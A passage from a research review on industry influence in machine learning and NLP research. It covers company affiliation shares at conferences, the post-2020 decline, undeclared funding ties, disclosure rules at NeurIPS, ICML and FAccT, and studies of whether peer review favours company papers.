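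At ACL 2022, 35% of authors in the United States had a company affiliation, compared with 31% in China and 19% in Europe. Among faculty whose records Abdalla and colleagues could find, 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe had received company funding. The researchers suggest that cultural or governance differences explain these gaps. It may matter just as much that the companies with the most authors are American and Chinese, and that people tend to work with nearby laboratories.

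The automatic search of the whole Anthology assigned 29% of company affiliations to the United States and 8% to China, but the rest of the ranking is doubtful. Mexico is level with Germany at 5% and ahead of the United Kingdom at 3%, probably because the software sometimes assigned affiliations to the wrong country.

Collaboration between companies and universities at AAAI and IJCAI is concentrated in China. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are there, and the other two are Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon in the United States. Among companies, Microsoft Research Asia had the most papers in the years listed up to 2017 and again in 2023, while Alibaba had the most in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft Research Asia is an American company's laboratory in China, so whether its papers count as American or Chinese depends on whether an audit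 goes by owner or location. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) looked up the institutions behind every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs.

The share is far lower away from these centres. At BRACIS, 7.2% of papers between 2015 and 2025 had a company co-author. The Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco was the company with the most papers, 13, followed by IBM Research with nine and the Brazilian language-model company Maritaca AI with six. The people who did the audit work for Maritaca AI.

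Five companies employed nearly half of the ACL 2022 authors with company jobs: Microsoft (17%), Alphabet (10%), Meta (8%), Amazon (6%) and Tencent (6%). Company grants to faculty were similarly concentrated, with 18% from Alphabet and 11% from IBM. Abdalla and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in the Anthology to younger companies such as Baidu, Meta and Salesforce.

They also give each company's share across the whole Anthology, starting with 12% for Microsoft, 8% for IBM and 7% for Alphabet. They describe these in a footnote as shares of all papers, but that is impossible, because all 45 companies they found together reached only 14% in the highest year. The figures are more likely to be shares of industry-affiliated papers or authors. They can be used to rank the companies but not to measure how much of NLP research each one takes part in.

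### The fall after 2020

Coakley and colleagues audited five conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though in 2024 it was still above its 2014 level. They call the decline "notable" but don't give its size, and they show the yearly shares only in a chart.

Other measures began to fall at about the same time. The share of mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and had fallen by 2023. Industry funding in Gnewuch and Ruas's data fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 conferences and found industry collaboration shrinking in ML but fairly stable in NLP, which fits the NLP figures above. These audits are not fully independent, since AAAI and IJCAI papers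 appear in at least three of them.

Changes in labelling are the least likely explanation for the decline. An audit could show a false decline if its method became less accurate at identifying companies, for example because many new start-ups appeared after 2022. But Coakley and colleagues put the same questions to the same model for every year, Yamauchi and Katsurai used a registry of research institutions, with people checking the doubtful cases, and Gnewuch and Ruas used funding records. It is unlikely that all three methods began to miss companies at around the same time.

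Faster academic growth is a better candidate explanation for the fall in industry's share, although in one sense it only restates the fall, since the share can't drop unless purely academic papers grow faster than industry ones. Coakley and colleagues say that fewer industry-affiliated papers are now being published, but their evidence is a share, which can fall while the number of papers rises. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 45%, say from 50% to below 27.5%. If the peak was in 2018, when there were 3,620 papers, the share would have had to drop by about 70%. A smaller decline would mean that companies published more papers at these conferences than before, and that academic output grew even faster.

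AAAI and IJCAI, by contrast, did not grow over the relevant years. Coakley and colleagues counted 2,240 papers at the two conferences combined in 2021 and 2,217 in 2023. The falling share of mixed papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai found therefore implies that the number of mixed papers also fell, which growth in academic output cannot explain.

Some of those papers may have gone to other conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established NLP researchers and found that the share of their papers at AAAI and IJCAI fell from 19% in 2015 to 7% in 2025, while the share at general ML conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR rose from about 4% to 31%. The study did not separate company researchers from academics, so this is only suggestive. But if company researchers moved in the same way, or sooner, AAAI and IJCAI would have lost industry papers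 even if companies were publishing as much as before.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are leaving conferences for arXiv and their own websites, which are cheaper and quicker. They cite the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4, which skipped peer review, but both appeared in 2023, after the decline in their data, and so cannot have caused it. Their audit measures funding, and a move to company websites would reduce the number of papers companies write more directly than the number of academic papers they fund. They also suggest that companies cut costs in a difficult economy, which would affect funding more directly. But grants usually take a year or more to turn into papers, so cuts in 2022 would have come too late to matter much.

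The preprint data offer a partial test of the move away from conferences. Of the arXiv papers that Maganur and Kejriwal's model could classify, 38% had a company author in 2021 and 35% in 2025. The model could not classify a large minority, which reached 37% of papers by 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of these unclassified papers for each year and assumed that the rest were similar. This adjustment puts the industry share at about 36% in 2021 and 2022, 32% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. With samples this small, these figures could be off by three to five points, so the 2023 dip may be sampling error.

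On this evidence, companies have not stopped publishing. The estimated number of arXiv preprints with a company author rose from about 4,500 in 2021 to about 16,300 in 2025, while companies' share of preprints held steady. That share should have fallen if companies had kept much more of their research secret or put it only on their own sites. We would expect a steady share if company researchers still post their papers but submit fewer of them to conferences, because conference authors often post on arXiv as well. The comparison is imperfect because the series starts only in 2021, when the conference peak was already ending, and because arXiv's AI section includes much applied work that would never have gone to NeurIPS.

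Companies may also have become more selective about what they publish. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI has become more profitable, companies have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that the papers they still send to conferences resemble ordinary academic research. A company could become more selective in this way and still post as many papers as before, so paper counts would not reveal the change.

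Coakley and colleagues have released their labels for all 56,800 papers. Anyone could use them to count industry papers at each conference in each year, which would show whether companies are publishing fewer papers there or whether the number of other papers is just growing faster.

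## How many industry ties go undeclared?

The shares in the previous section mostly count ties that authors show in their papers, usually as an affiliation. A past grant, internship or consulting fee appears only if an author mentions it. Measuring how often authors mention such ties requires comparing their papers with another record of the same people. The best such comparison comes from research on social media, where about half the papers in a group of leading journals had a tie to a technology company but only about a fifth showed one. The evidence from ML and NLP is less direct. Formal declarations were very rare before 2020, and many researchers have company ties, but the studies do not match the ties to the papers, so the share that authors leave out is unknown.

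### Declarations in ML and NLP papers

Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML papers from 2015 to 2019 for "conflict of interest", its plural, and "disclosure". Three papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, while roughly a thousand purely academic papers, or 15% to 20% of such papers, mentioned a company in their acknowledgements.

This does not mean that a thousand teams hid something. An author who thanks Google for a grant has told readers about it, even if she doesn't call it a conflict. But acknowledgements usually leave out money that did not pay for the paper, such as a consulting fee. The search would also have missed statements headed "competing interests", the wording NeurIPS now uses. Even if it missed several dozen, such statements would still be very rare.

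NeurIPS authors were not breaking a rule, either. NeurIPS introduced its disclosure requirement in 2020 and was one of the first large AI conferences to have one, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*. The three statements therefore show how rarely authors disclosed ties voluntarily when few conferences required it.

*Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, suggests that industry ties still go undeclared in at least one area of NLP. It covers 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education. Thirty had an author from a company and 20 thanked a company in the acknowledgements. Few disclosed or discussed a conflict of interest arising from their funding, though the review does not give a number. Conflicts are plausible because the most common subject was automated marking,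 which testing companies sell. Most of the papers came from two specialist workshops, so the result may not hold for the main NLP conferences.

### What the CVs add

Abdalla and colleagues studied the CVs of ACL 2022 researchers and found company ties for 66% of the faculty and 74% of the students whose records were online.

These figures show how common industry ties are, but not how many go undeclared. The team notes that few authors report funding or employment in their acknowledgements, but it did not check the 681 people's papers against their CVs. The CVs also cover whole careers, so a professor who had one company grant in 2009 counts towards the 66%, although no conference would expect her to declare it now.

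The 66% may also be too high, because it leaves out the professors whose funding the coders marked as "unknown". Suppose that, of 100 professors, 50 list company money, 26 have full CVs without any, and 24 have CVs too thin to judge. The study's method would give 50 out of 76, or 66%, but the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 74%. (The team does not report the real number of unknowns alongside its result.)

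Even 50% would be far above the 9% of papers for which Gnewuch and Ruas found a company funder in 2022. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. A professor's company grant may have paid for a different project, so she would have no reason to thank the company in the paper. Whether she should declare the grant anyway depends on the venue's rule.

### A measured comparison from social media research

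*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared authors' declarations with public records for 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It looked for ties to four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. An author had a tie if they had worked for one of these companies, received money from it, or written a paper with one of its employees.

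The team found these ties in OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, and in companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. It then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source. A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's period for declaring interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The team also read any CVs it could find for editors and reviewers.

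| What the team counted | Out of | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee as an author | 295 papers | 8% | 5–12% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 295 papers | 13% | 10–17% |
| Papers that show a tie anywhere in the text | 295 papers | 20% | 15–25% |
| Papers with a tie, shown or not | 295 papers | 49% | 43–55% |
| Papers that declare no competing interests but have a tie | 227 papers | 42% | 36–49% |
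| Editors with a tie | 80 editors | 34% | 23–43% |
| Papers whose editor had a tie | 167 papers | 35% | 27–42% |
| Named reviewers with a tie | 82 reviewers | 30% | 20–40% |

Of about 145 papers with an industry tie, about 59 disclosed it somewhere and the rest, roughly three in five, did not. Some of the roughly 95 papers that wrongly declared no competing interests mentioned the company elsewhere, perhaps in a funding note, where a reader who checked only the declaration would miss it.

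Not all of these authors broke a rule, however. The most common tie was past collaboration, and a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee could honestly believe that she had nothing to declare. The team distinguishes "disclosable ties" from competing interests. If it had counted only grants and jobs, the undeclared share would have been different, and each undeclared tie would have looked more serious. Papers that disclosed their ties and papers that did not had a similar mix of the three kinds, so authors do not seem to have been declaring money and leaving out collaborations.

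The team also has evidence that it missed many ties. When it compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The true share of papers with a tie is therefore probably above 49%, though many of the missing years may belong to people the team had already identified through another grant or collaboration.

Authors do not appear to have become more likely to declare ties over time. Those with ten years of company funding and collaboration disclosed ties in about 58% of their papers, compared with about 52% for those with a single year, a difference that could be due to chance.

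Outsiders cannot recheck the labels, because the team has withheld its data to protect the people in it. Some of its members also wrote the critique of industry influence discussed in the first section. Their own unusually detailed declaration includes accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two meetings, a paid talk at Amazon, and a 2018 Meta grant that named one author, who received no money from it. Few of these items would show up in a search of affiliations or funders.

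The three-in-five figure can't be applied directly to ML, because the study covers four companies and a handful of general science journals, and company ties in ML may be both more common and more openly acknowledged. The result is still a warning for conferences that have recently introduced disclosure rules, because these journals also had rules and most of the ties went undeclared.

### Editors, reviewers and organisers

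Industry ties among the people who judge a paper can also affect it. In the social media study, 35% of the 167 articles edited by academics had an editor with a recent company tie. None of the published articles mentioned these ties, though the editors may have told the journals privately, which the team could not see.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that 34% of editors had an industry tie, compared with 21% of authors. Some or all of this difference could come from a more thorough search for editors' ties. The team read editors' CVs but not authors', and it had shown how much the public records leave out.

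They also found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties were by those editors' recent co-authors, compared with none of the papers handled by other editors. The 11% is only about six papers. That would be a reason to check the journals' recusal rules, but it is not enough to establish that company ties lead editors to favour their co-authors.

A shortage of experts without industry ties may explain more. Ties were concentrated among the most prominent researchers, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had one. Editors would have had few experienced reviewers without ties to choose from.

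The team had to extrapolate reviewers' ties from the 82 who had agreed to be named, 30% of whom had a recent tie. If anonymous reviewers are similar and each paper has two, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The team applied this to the 101 papers with no known tie among authors or editors, and estimated that 80% of all the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. (Its rounded figures give 83%, which is within its margin of error.) This is its least secure result, because people who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. The team also counted a reviewer's old collaboration the same as an author's salary from Meta.

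Area chairs at ML conferences do much of what these editors do. Like the NeurIPS and ACL rules described in the first section, ICML's 2026 rules for reviewers do not list research grants as a conflict, so an area chair could handle a paper by her funder's staff unless she reported the grant herself.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) reports that at least nine members of FAccT's steering committee and at least one member of its executive committee listed a technology company as their affiliation. These companies included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sony. Young and colleagues mention that other committee members had large company grants or had worked in industry, but do not count them. Companies were six of the eleven sponsors in 2021 and five of eleven in 2019, and the rest were foundations and other non-profits. Young and colleagues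 call companies the primary sponsors, which may be true of the money, but they do not give the amounts.

Affiliations and sponsors at FAccT are public, so the complaint there is about influence more than secrecy. Faculty funding is harder to see. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla counted the professors at four universities who had past financial relationships with industry. Young and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a large majority of the faculty working on AI ethics had received money from Big Tech. The finding covers only a few leading departments, and a past grant does not show that a professor's later work was biased. Still, anyone seeking a well-known AI ethicist's opinion on a technology company has reason to ask about funding, since a university affiliation doesn't reveal it.

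### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires two statements in the final version of every accepted paper. The first lists outside support for the work itself over the 36 months before submission. The second lists other financial relationships from the same period that could seem to have influenced the authors. These must be listed whatever the amount, even if the money did not pay for the research, as long as the company is broadly relevant to it.

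This rule is broader than any of the audits. In the first section's examples, the professor who compares her funder's models with those of its rivals would have to list her grant, and the former intern would have to list her paid internship if it fell within the 36 months.

The disclosure rule exempts an author's primary affiliation, which readers can already see. It covers income "paid or promised", which would include an accepted job offer but not the hope of one. It excludes friendships with former colleagues and ties that ended more than three years ago.

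A bigger gap is that the rule applies only to accepted papers. Authors often post a preprint months before the decision, and readers may cite it without opening the final version. Authors can also make a rejected paper public on the reviewing site, with their names attached but no obligation to add the statements.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which sets out the 2026 rules, requires authors to declare conflicts earlier, when they submit. It gives the example of a company that pays for work evaluating or promoting its own product. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, and an integrity chair see the declaration. If the chairs decide it matters to the assessment, they can pass on limited details without revealing the authors' names. If the paper is accepted, its authors add a brief statement for readers.

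The ICML rule applies to financial and "other substantive conflicts", so in principle it could cover the former intern's loyalties. But it requires authors to disclose only what others could reasonably perceive as an influence on the submission, and it sets no time period. Two authors with the same old grant could disagree about whether to declare it, and neither would be clearly wrong. The NeurIPS rule leaves less to the author's judgment because it specifies the period and gives examples of what to list.

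Bosten and Kleinberg pointed out in 2025 that ACL's code of ethics did not require NLP authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement, although they have to write one when they publish in academic journals.

FAccT had the most explicit instructions, at least in the 2022 version set out in its *Funding Sources Disclosure*. Authors had to cover 36 months, include patents, royalties, and consulting or speaking fees, and list any relationship they were unsure about. According to Young and colleagues, authors could also use an optional section to describe the part a funder or employer had played at each stage of the research. This is often more useful to readers than the funder's name, because a company that donated computing time had less chance to shape the result than one that chose the tests.

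All of these rules depend on authors to report their own ties. An author may leave one out because she is hiding it, has forgotten it, or does not know about it. Young and colleagues note that laboratories and departments often pool their money, so a student may not know which company is paying for her work.

### Does disclosure help?

Bosten and Kleinberg propose that ACL authors declare whether they have a conflict of interest, and what kind, by ticking a box or writing a short statement when they submit a paper. They think this would do much to reduce the harm. A box alone would add little, because by their definition every paper with a company author has a conflict, and the author line already shows that. A description of the conflict would be more useful, since it could include the grants and internships that their audit missed.

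The main objection to requiring disclosure comes from work by Cain and colleagues, which Hagendorff and Meding summarise. Cain and colleagues found that people do not discount a biased expert's claims enough after learning of the conflict, and that disclosure sometimes makes them trust the expert more. Experts may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have disclosed a conflict. On this view, a conference that required disclosure statements could end up with bolder claims and readers no better able to resist them.

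Hagendorff and Meding reply only that conferences should not drop transparency statements entirely, despite their side effects. A stronger reply is that editors and funders can also use disclosures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that an editor who knows about a tie can look for an independent reviewer, and that a public funder can direct its money to researchers without company support. Neither use requires a reader to judge how far to discount a claim. Disclosures would also let auditors compare the results of funded and unfunded papers, which is difficult when a paper with no declared funder might still have one.

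This reply doesn't remove the risk of exaggeration. It is uncertain how serious that risk is for ML papers, since a paper differs from personal advice. Reviewers can demand that authors tone down a claim, and other researchers can sometimes rerun the experiments. Those checks are weakest when a company keeps its model or data private, and the conflict is also likely to be strongest in those cases.

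Industry ties can create serious conflicts of interest even when authors are open about them. In a 2021 FAccT paper, Wilson and colleagues audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. They found that the software met an American guideline under which the selection rate for any group should be at least four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Pymetrics had funded the university team and agreed the scope of the audit with it, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

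The published paper disclosed all this, and also stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues object that the reviewers may not have known, because they saw an anonymous version and FAccT did not then require full funding disclosure during review. They also doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit, a plausible suspicion that can't be checked. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", and customers who read only the advertisement would not have seen the paper's disclosure.

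The ICML procedure could have helped with the first problem, because the program chairs would have known about the funding and could have warned the reviewers. It would not have affected the advertising. To address that, a conference would need a rule about what kinds of company involvement are allowed in a study that is called an audit, or a second assessment by people the company did not pay.

Young and colleagues also want the field to build a shared registry of research funding. Laboratories, departments and universities would report their funders over time, in a format that different institutions could use, and data stewards at the Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors FAccT, could decide what to publish. Authors would not have to reconstruct three years of income for every paper, and the registry would help students who do not know where their stipends come from. Individuals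 would still have to report private consulting and shares themselves. The registry would also need universities to cooperate, and some may not want to publish how much they receive from companies.

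## Are papers with industry authors more likely to be accepted?

Reviewers who can see authors' names appear to favour papers from the most famous technology companies. At conferences that hide the names, there is little evidence of any company advantage. In the one study that tested individual companies, Microsoft's papers were less likely to be accepted than other papers with the same review scores. Much of the research measures the fame of authors or universities, which is a poor substitute for measuring company ties. Most of it also comes from a single conference, ICLR, which makes rejected submissions public.

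### Why published papers cannot settle it

Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 35% of EMNLP papers. That share depends on how many papers companies submitted and on how often the conference accepted them, and an audit of published papers cannot separate the two. The missing number is industry's share of submissions:

industry acceptance rate = overall acceptance rate × (industry share of accepted papers ÷ industry share of submitted papers)

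The share of published papers with a company author doesn't show whether industry papers are more likely to be accepted, because it also depends on how many were submitted. Suppose EMNLP accepts a quarter of its submissions, and 35% of its published papers have a company author. If 35% of submissions also had one, industry papers were accepted 25% of the time, the same as other papers. If only 25% of submissions did, industry papers were accepted 35% of the time and the rest about 22%. If 45% did, industry papers were accepted about 19% of the time and the rest about 30%. A rising share is also ambiguous, because companies could have had more success or submitted more papers.

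Many studies of acceptance use ICLR's records because the conference puts every submission online with its reviews, scores and decision, and names the authors once the decisions are out. Most conferences keep their rejections private, and the rejected papers that NeurIPS authors choose to release may not be typical.

### What happens when reviewers see the names

The best experiment took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, and only one group saw authors' names and affiliations on the reviewing site (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, but 47 papers received only three reviews.

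The team then modelled the chance that a single-blind reviewer would give a paper a positive score, using scores from reviewers who could not see the authors' names to control for quality. They counted a paper as coming from a top company if any author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Effect on the odds of a positive score | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
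| An author at a top company | 90 | × 2.10 | 1.3–3.4 | 0.002 |
| A famous author | 81 | × 1.63 | 1.1–2.5 | 0.027 |
| An author at a top-50 university | 135 | × 1.58 | 1.1–2.3 | 0.012 |
| Mostly academic authors | 370 | × 1.07 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.775 |

In this model, a paper of average quality with none of the listed features has about a 14% chance of a positive score from a single-blind reviewer. Adding a top-company author raises the chance to about 25%. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that an anonymous paper would need to be almost one standard deviation better to get the same increase.

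The last row of the table comes closest to comparing academia with everyone else. After controlling for top companies, top universities and famous authors, papers with mostly academic authors did about as well as the others, which include papers from smaller companies, governments and non-profits. So reviewers seem to have responded to a few famous names and not to industry in general, though the range is wide enough that a moderate difference is still possible.

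Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. Single-blind reviewers bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for double-blind reviewers, and their odds of bidding for a paper from a top company were 17% higher.

The figure of 2.10 may be too high. When two reviewers who could not see the names scored the same paper, their scores had a correlation of only 0.38, so those scores are a rough guide to its quality. If papers from top companies were better than those scores suggest, single-blind reviewers would have rated them higher even without noticing the names, and the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the names. Bidding also complicates the estimate, since single-blind reviewers may have chosen papers by authors whose work they already admired.

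However, the PDFs included no author names for either group. Reviewers who worked only from the PDF may have paid little attention to who wrote the paper, in which case the true effect of names could be larger.

The experiment measured scores and not acceptance, because it stopped before the decisions. The organisers did not want a paper's chance of acceptance to depend on which group reviewed it. Two of the three researchers worked for Google, one of the four companies whose papers did better. They recommended that WSDM move to double-blind review, which would remove that advantage.

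In an earlier economics experiment, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review between 1987 and 1989. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. Those authors may not have been mainly company researchers.

### Hiding the names

ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) used the switch as a natural experiment. The study sorted each year's submissions into three equal groups by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work. In the most-cited group, average scores fell after the switch (p = 0.0035). Scores in the other two groups did not change significantly, and no group's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, both double-blind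 years.

Acceptance rates did not change significantly in any group. ICLR accepted about half of its submissions in those years, by the team's definition, and many papers by highly cited authors were good enough to be accepted without the extra points. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers, losing the same number of points could lead to more rejections for highly cited authors.

The result also depends on the method. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect with a standard regression, which assumes that the effect grows steadily with prestige (p = 0.68). The drop appeared only when they split the papers into groups. Because they measured prestige by citations, a well-cited professor and a well-cited Google researcher belong to the same group. The study is evidence that hiding names reduces the benefit of fame, but it does not isolate the benefit of a company's name.

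Double-blind review does not always hide authors' identities. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which software identified anonymous papers' authors 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Reviewers may also guess which company a paper came from if it relies on that company's private data.

Reviewers can most easily learn who wrote a submission by seeing a preprint. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) examined about 5,000 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020. Among papers by well-known authors, those posted on arXiv before or during review had a higher acceptance rate than the rest. Among papers by the least-known authors, those posted early had a lower acceptance rate, though this difference was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of fame.

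The team stresses that these are only correlations. Authors may post the papers they are proudest of, and a polished paper may do well whether or not anyone knows who wrote it. Comparing papers with the same review scores reduces this problem, because reviewers have already judged each paper's quality.

### Company papers with equal scores

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of comparison for ICLR 2020, which had 2,560 submissions. It focused on area chairs' decisions because if area chairs accept one paper and reject another with the same average score, something other than that score must explain the difference. It examined papers from large companies because 26 of the 115 area chairs were affiliated with Google or DeepMind.

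The method, logistic regression, predicts the chance of acceptance from the average score and a yes-or-no marker for the institution. Its coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are hard to interpret directly. The coefficient for universities in the top ten, for example, is 0.2969. To see what this means, take a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance:

- Its odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.
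- Adding the coefficient gives log-odds of 0.2969.
- The new odds are e^0.2969, or about 1.35.
- The new chance is 1.35 ÷ (1 + 1.35), or about 57%.

The same coefficient would raise a 10% chance of acceptance to only 13%, and a 95% chance to 96%, so an institutional advantage of this size matters mainly for papers near the cutoff.

Dividing the coefficient for a top-ten university by the one for the average score (2.4354) converts it to review points. A top-ten university is equivalent to about 0.12 of a point, on a scale where reviewers could give 1, 3, 6 or 8. This model also controls for the reputation of the last author, usually the senior one. Tran and colleagues describe the university effect as significant, but its p-value of 0.072 narrowly misses the usual threshold. Without the reputation measure, the effect is 0.15 of a point (p = 0.028).

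The table applies the same conversion to the companies. The ranges come from the standard errors that the team reports.

| Institution | Effect in review points | p-value | Chance for a paper that would otherwise have 50% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind (303 papers) | about 0 | 0.93 | 50% | 39–60% |
| Facebook (110 papers) | +0.07 | 0.63 | 54% | 37–71% |
| Microsoft (92 papers) | −0.50 | 0.003 | 23% | 12–40% |
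| Top-ten universities | +0.12 | 0.07 | 57% | 49–65% |

The paper's text reports a boost of 0.007 points for Google, but the underlying coefficient is slightly negative. Either way, the effect is too small to matter. Although many area chairs had Google ties, the study found no sign that Google's papers got favourable decisions. But the ranges around these estimates are wide, so the data are also consistent with an advantage for Google as large as the one for top universities, and a much larger one for Facebook.

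The Microsoft penalty is harder to explain. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), another version of the study, reports a slightly larger penalty (−0.52 points) after adjusting for the last author's reputation. The team tested about a dozen institutions, so one or two might look unusual by chance, but a p-value of 0.003 would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. However, the result covers 92 papers from one year, and there is no obvious reason why area chairs would be harder on Microsoft than on Google or Facebook. Unless the result is repeated in other years, it is weak evidence of a general prejudice against company papers.

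These results also describe only the final decision after review. If reviewers gave company papers higher scores because they recognised the authors, or lower scores because they disliked papers that outsiders can't reproduce, comparing papers with equal scores would not show it. The study compares each company's papers with all other papers, including those from other companies.

### Borderline papers

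Area chairs have the most influence over papers with borderline scores, and decisions on those papers are partly random. In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, and about 26% of those papers got conflicting decisions. If affiliation has any influence, it is most likely to affect borderline papers.

In *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022, all with average scores between 5 and 7. They took the 1,585 papers whose authors' institutions ranked in the top 30% on average and paired each with a paper from the rest that had nearly the same reviewer scores and a similar year and topic. They also balanced the two groups on features such as length, number of figures and the tone of the reviews.

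Among the informative pairs, those with different outcomes, the area chairs accepted the paper from the higher-ranked institutions in 178 and the other paper in 218. The odds ratio is 178 ÷ 218, or 0.82 (95% CI 0.67 to 1.00), which is weak evidence against a bias towards prestigious institutions. A stricter design, which compared the top 20% with papers from much lower-ranked institutions, gave almost the same odds ratio (0.83), but with fewer pairs the confidence interval included 1 (0.64 to 1.07).

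Chen and colleagues ranked institutions, including companies, by their number of previous ICLR papers, so a company that publishes there often would be near the top alongside the leading universities. The study therefore bears on industry more directly than one that ranks only universities. But it does not separate companies from universities, so a bonus for one could hide a penalty for the other.

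*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), the largest study of borderline papers, found a small gap in favor of papers with an author at a top-25 computer science institution. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki collected 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 and selected the 10,416 with scores closest to the cutoff. The comparison by institution starts in 2021 because the records do not give affiliations for 2019 and 2020. At equal scores, papers without a top-25 author had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one half of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other.

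The top-25 list does not include companies, and according to an appendix, industry laboratories count as outside the top 25. A paper written entirely at Google is therefore in the same group as one from a little-known university, and a paper by Google and Stanford researchers counts as prestigious because of Stanford. The study measures university prestige, so the gap is not evidence that company ties help or hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

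The gap is uncertain even as a measure of university prestige. When Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random thousands of times, gaps at least as large appeared often (p = 0.67 in one half of the data and 0.20 in the other). Papers from the top ten institutions also had an advantage of only 0.5 points over papers from outside the top 25, while those from institutions ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points. The top ten should gain the most if area chairs were impressed by famous names.

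The best support comes from ICLR 2026, which the team chose as a test before collecting the data. Among 5,486 borderline papers, the gap was 2.8 points, and random shuffling rarely produced one as large (p = 0.033). However, *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reports that after a security incident on the reviewing site, ICLR reset its 2026 scores to their values before authors replied to reviewers. If authors at leading universities wrote more convincing replies, area chairs might have accepted more of their papers for good reasons that the recorded scores do not reflect.

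The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified through a preprint posted before the decision, and 0.2 points among the others. This suggests that area chairs who know who the authors are give some weight to their university. It is not proof, because authors choose whether to post a preprint and there is no record of whether an area chair saw it. A company's name could have the same effect. Tran and colleagues found that papers from Google, Facebook and Microsoft tended to do better if they were on arXiv during review, but the difference was not statistically significant.

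### Did area chairs set a higher bar?

An acceptance gap at equal scores could mean that area chairs are unfair to outsiders, or that they notice differences in quality that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at what happened to the papers later.

If area chairs demand more from authors outside the top 25 institutions, only the stronger of those authors' borderline papers will be accepted, and these should do better later than accepted papers from top-25 institutions. Their rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers, because a fair process would have accepted some of them. The team tested both predictions using citations, two measures of novelty and a measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work. For rejected papers, it also looked at where they eventually appeared. It ran the same tests for country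 and gender, for 27 tests in total.

None of the 27 tests gave reliable evidence that a group with a lower acceptance rate also faced a higher bar. But only nine of the tests concern university prestige, and three of those gave no usable estimate. In the three prestige tests that were statistically significant, papers from outside the top 25 universities did worse later, the opposite of what we would expect if they had faced a higher bar.

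That could happen even if area chairs were unfair. Papers from famous universities attract attention partly because of where they come from, so they may be cited more than equally good papers from elsewhere. This could hide the effects of a higher bar for those other papers. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that area chairs may treat a famous university as a sign of quality and be right on average. These tests would not detect that shortcut, which double-blind review is meant to prevent.

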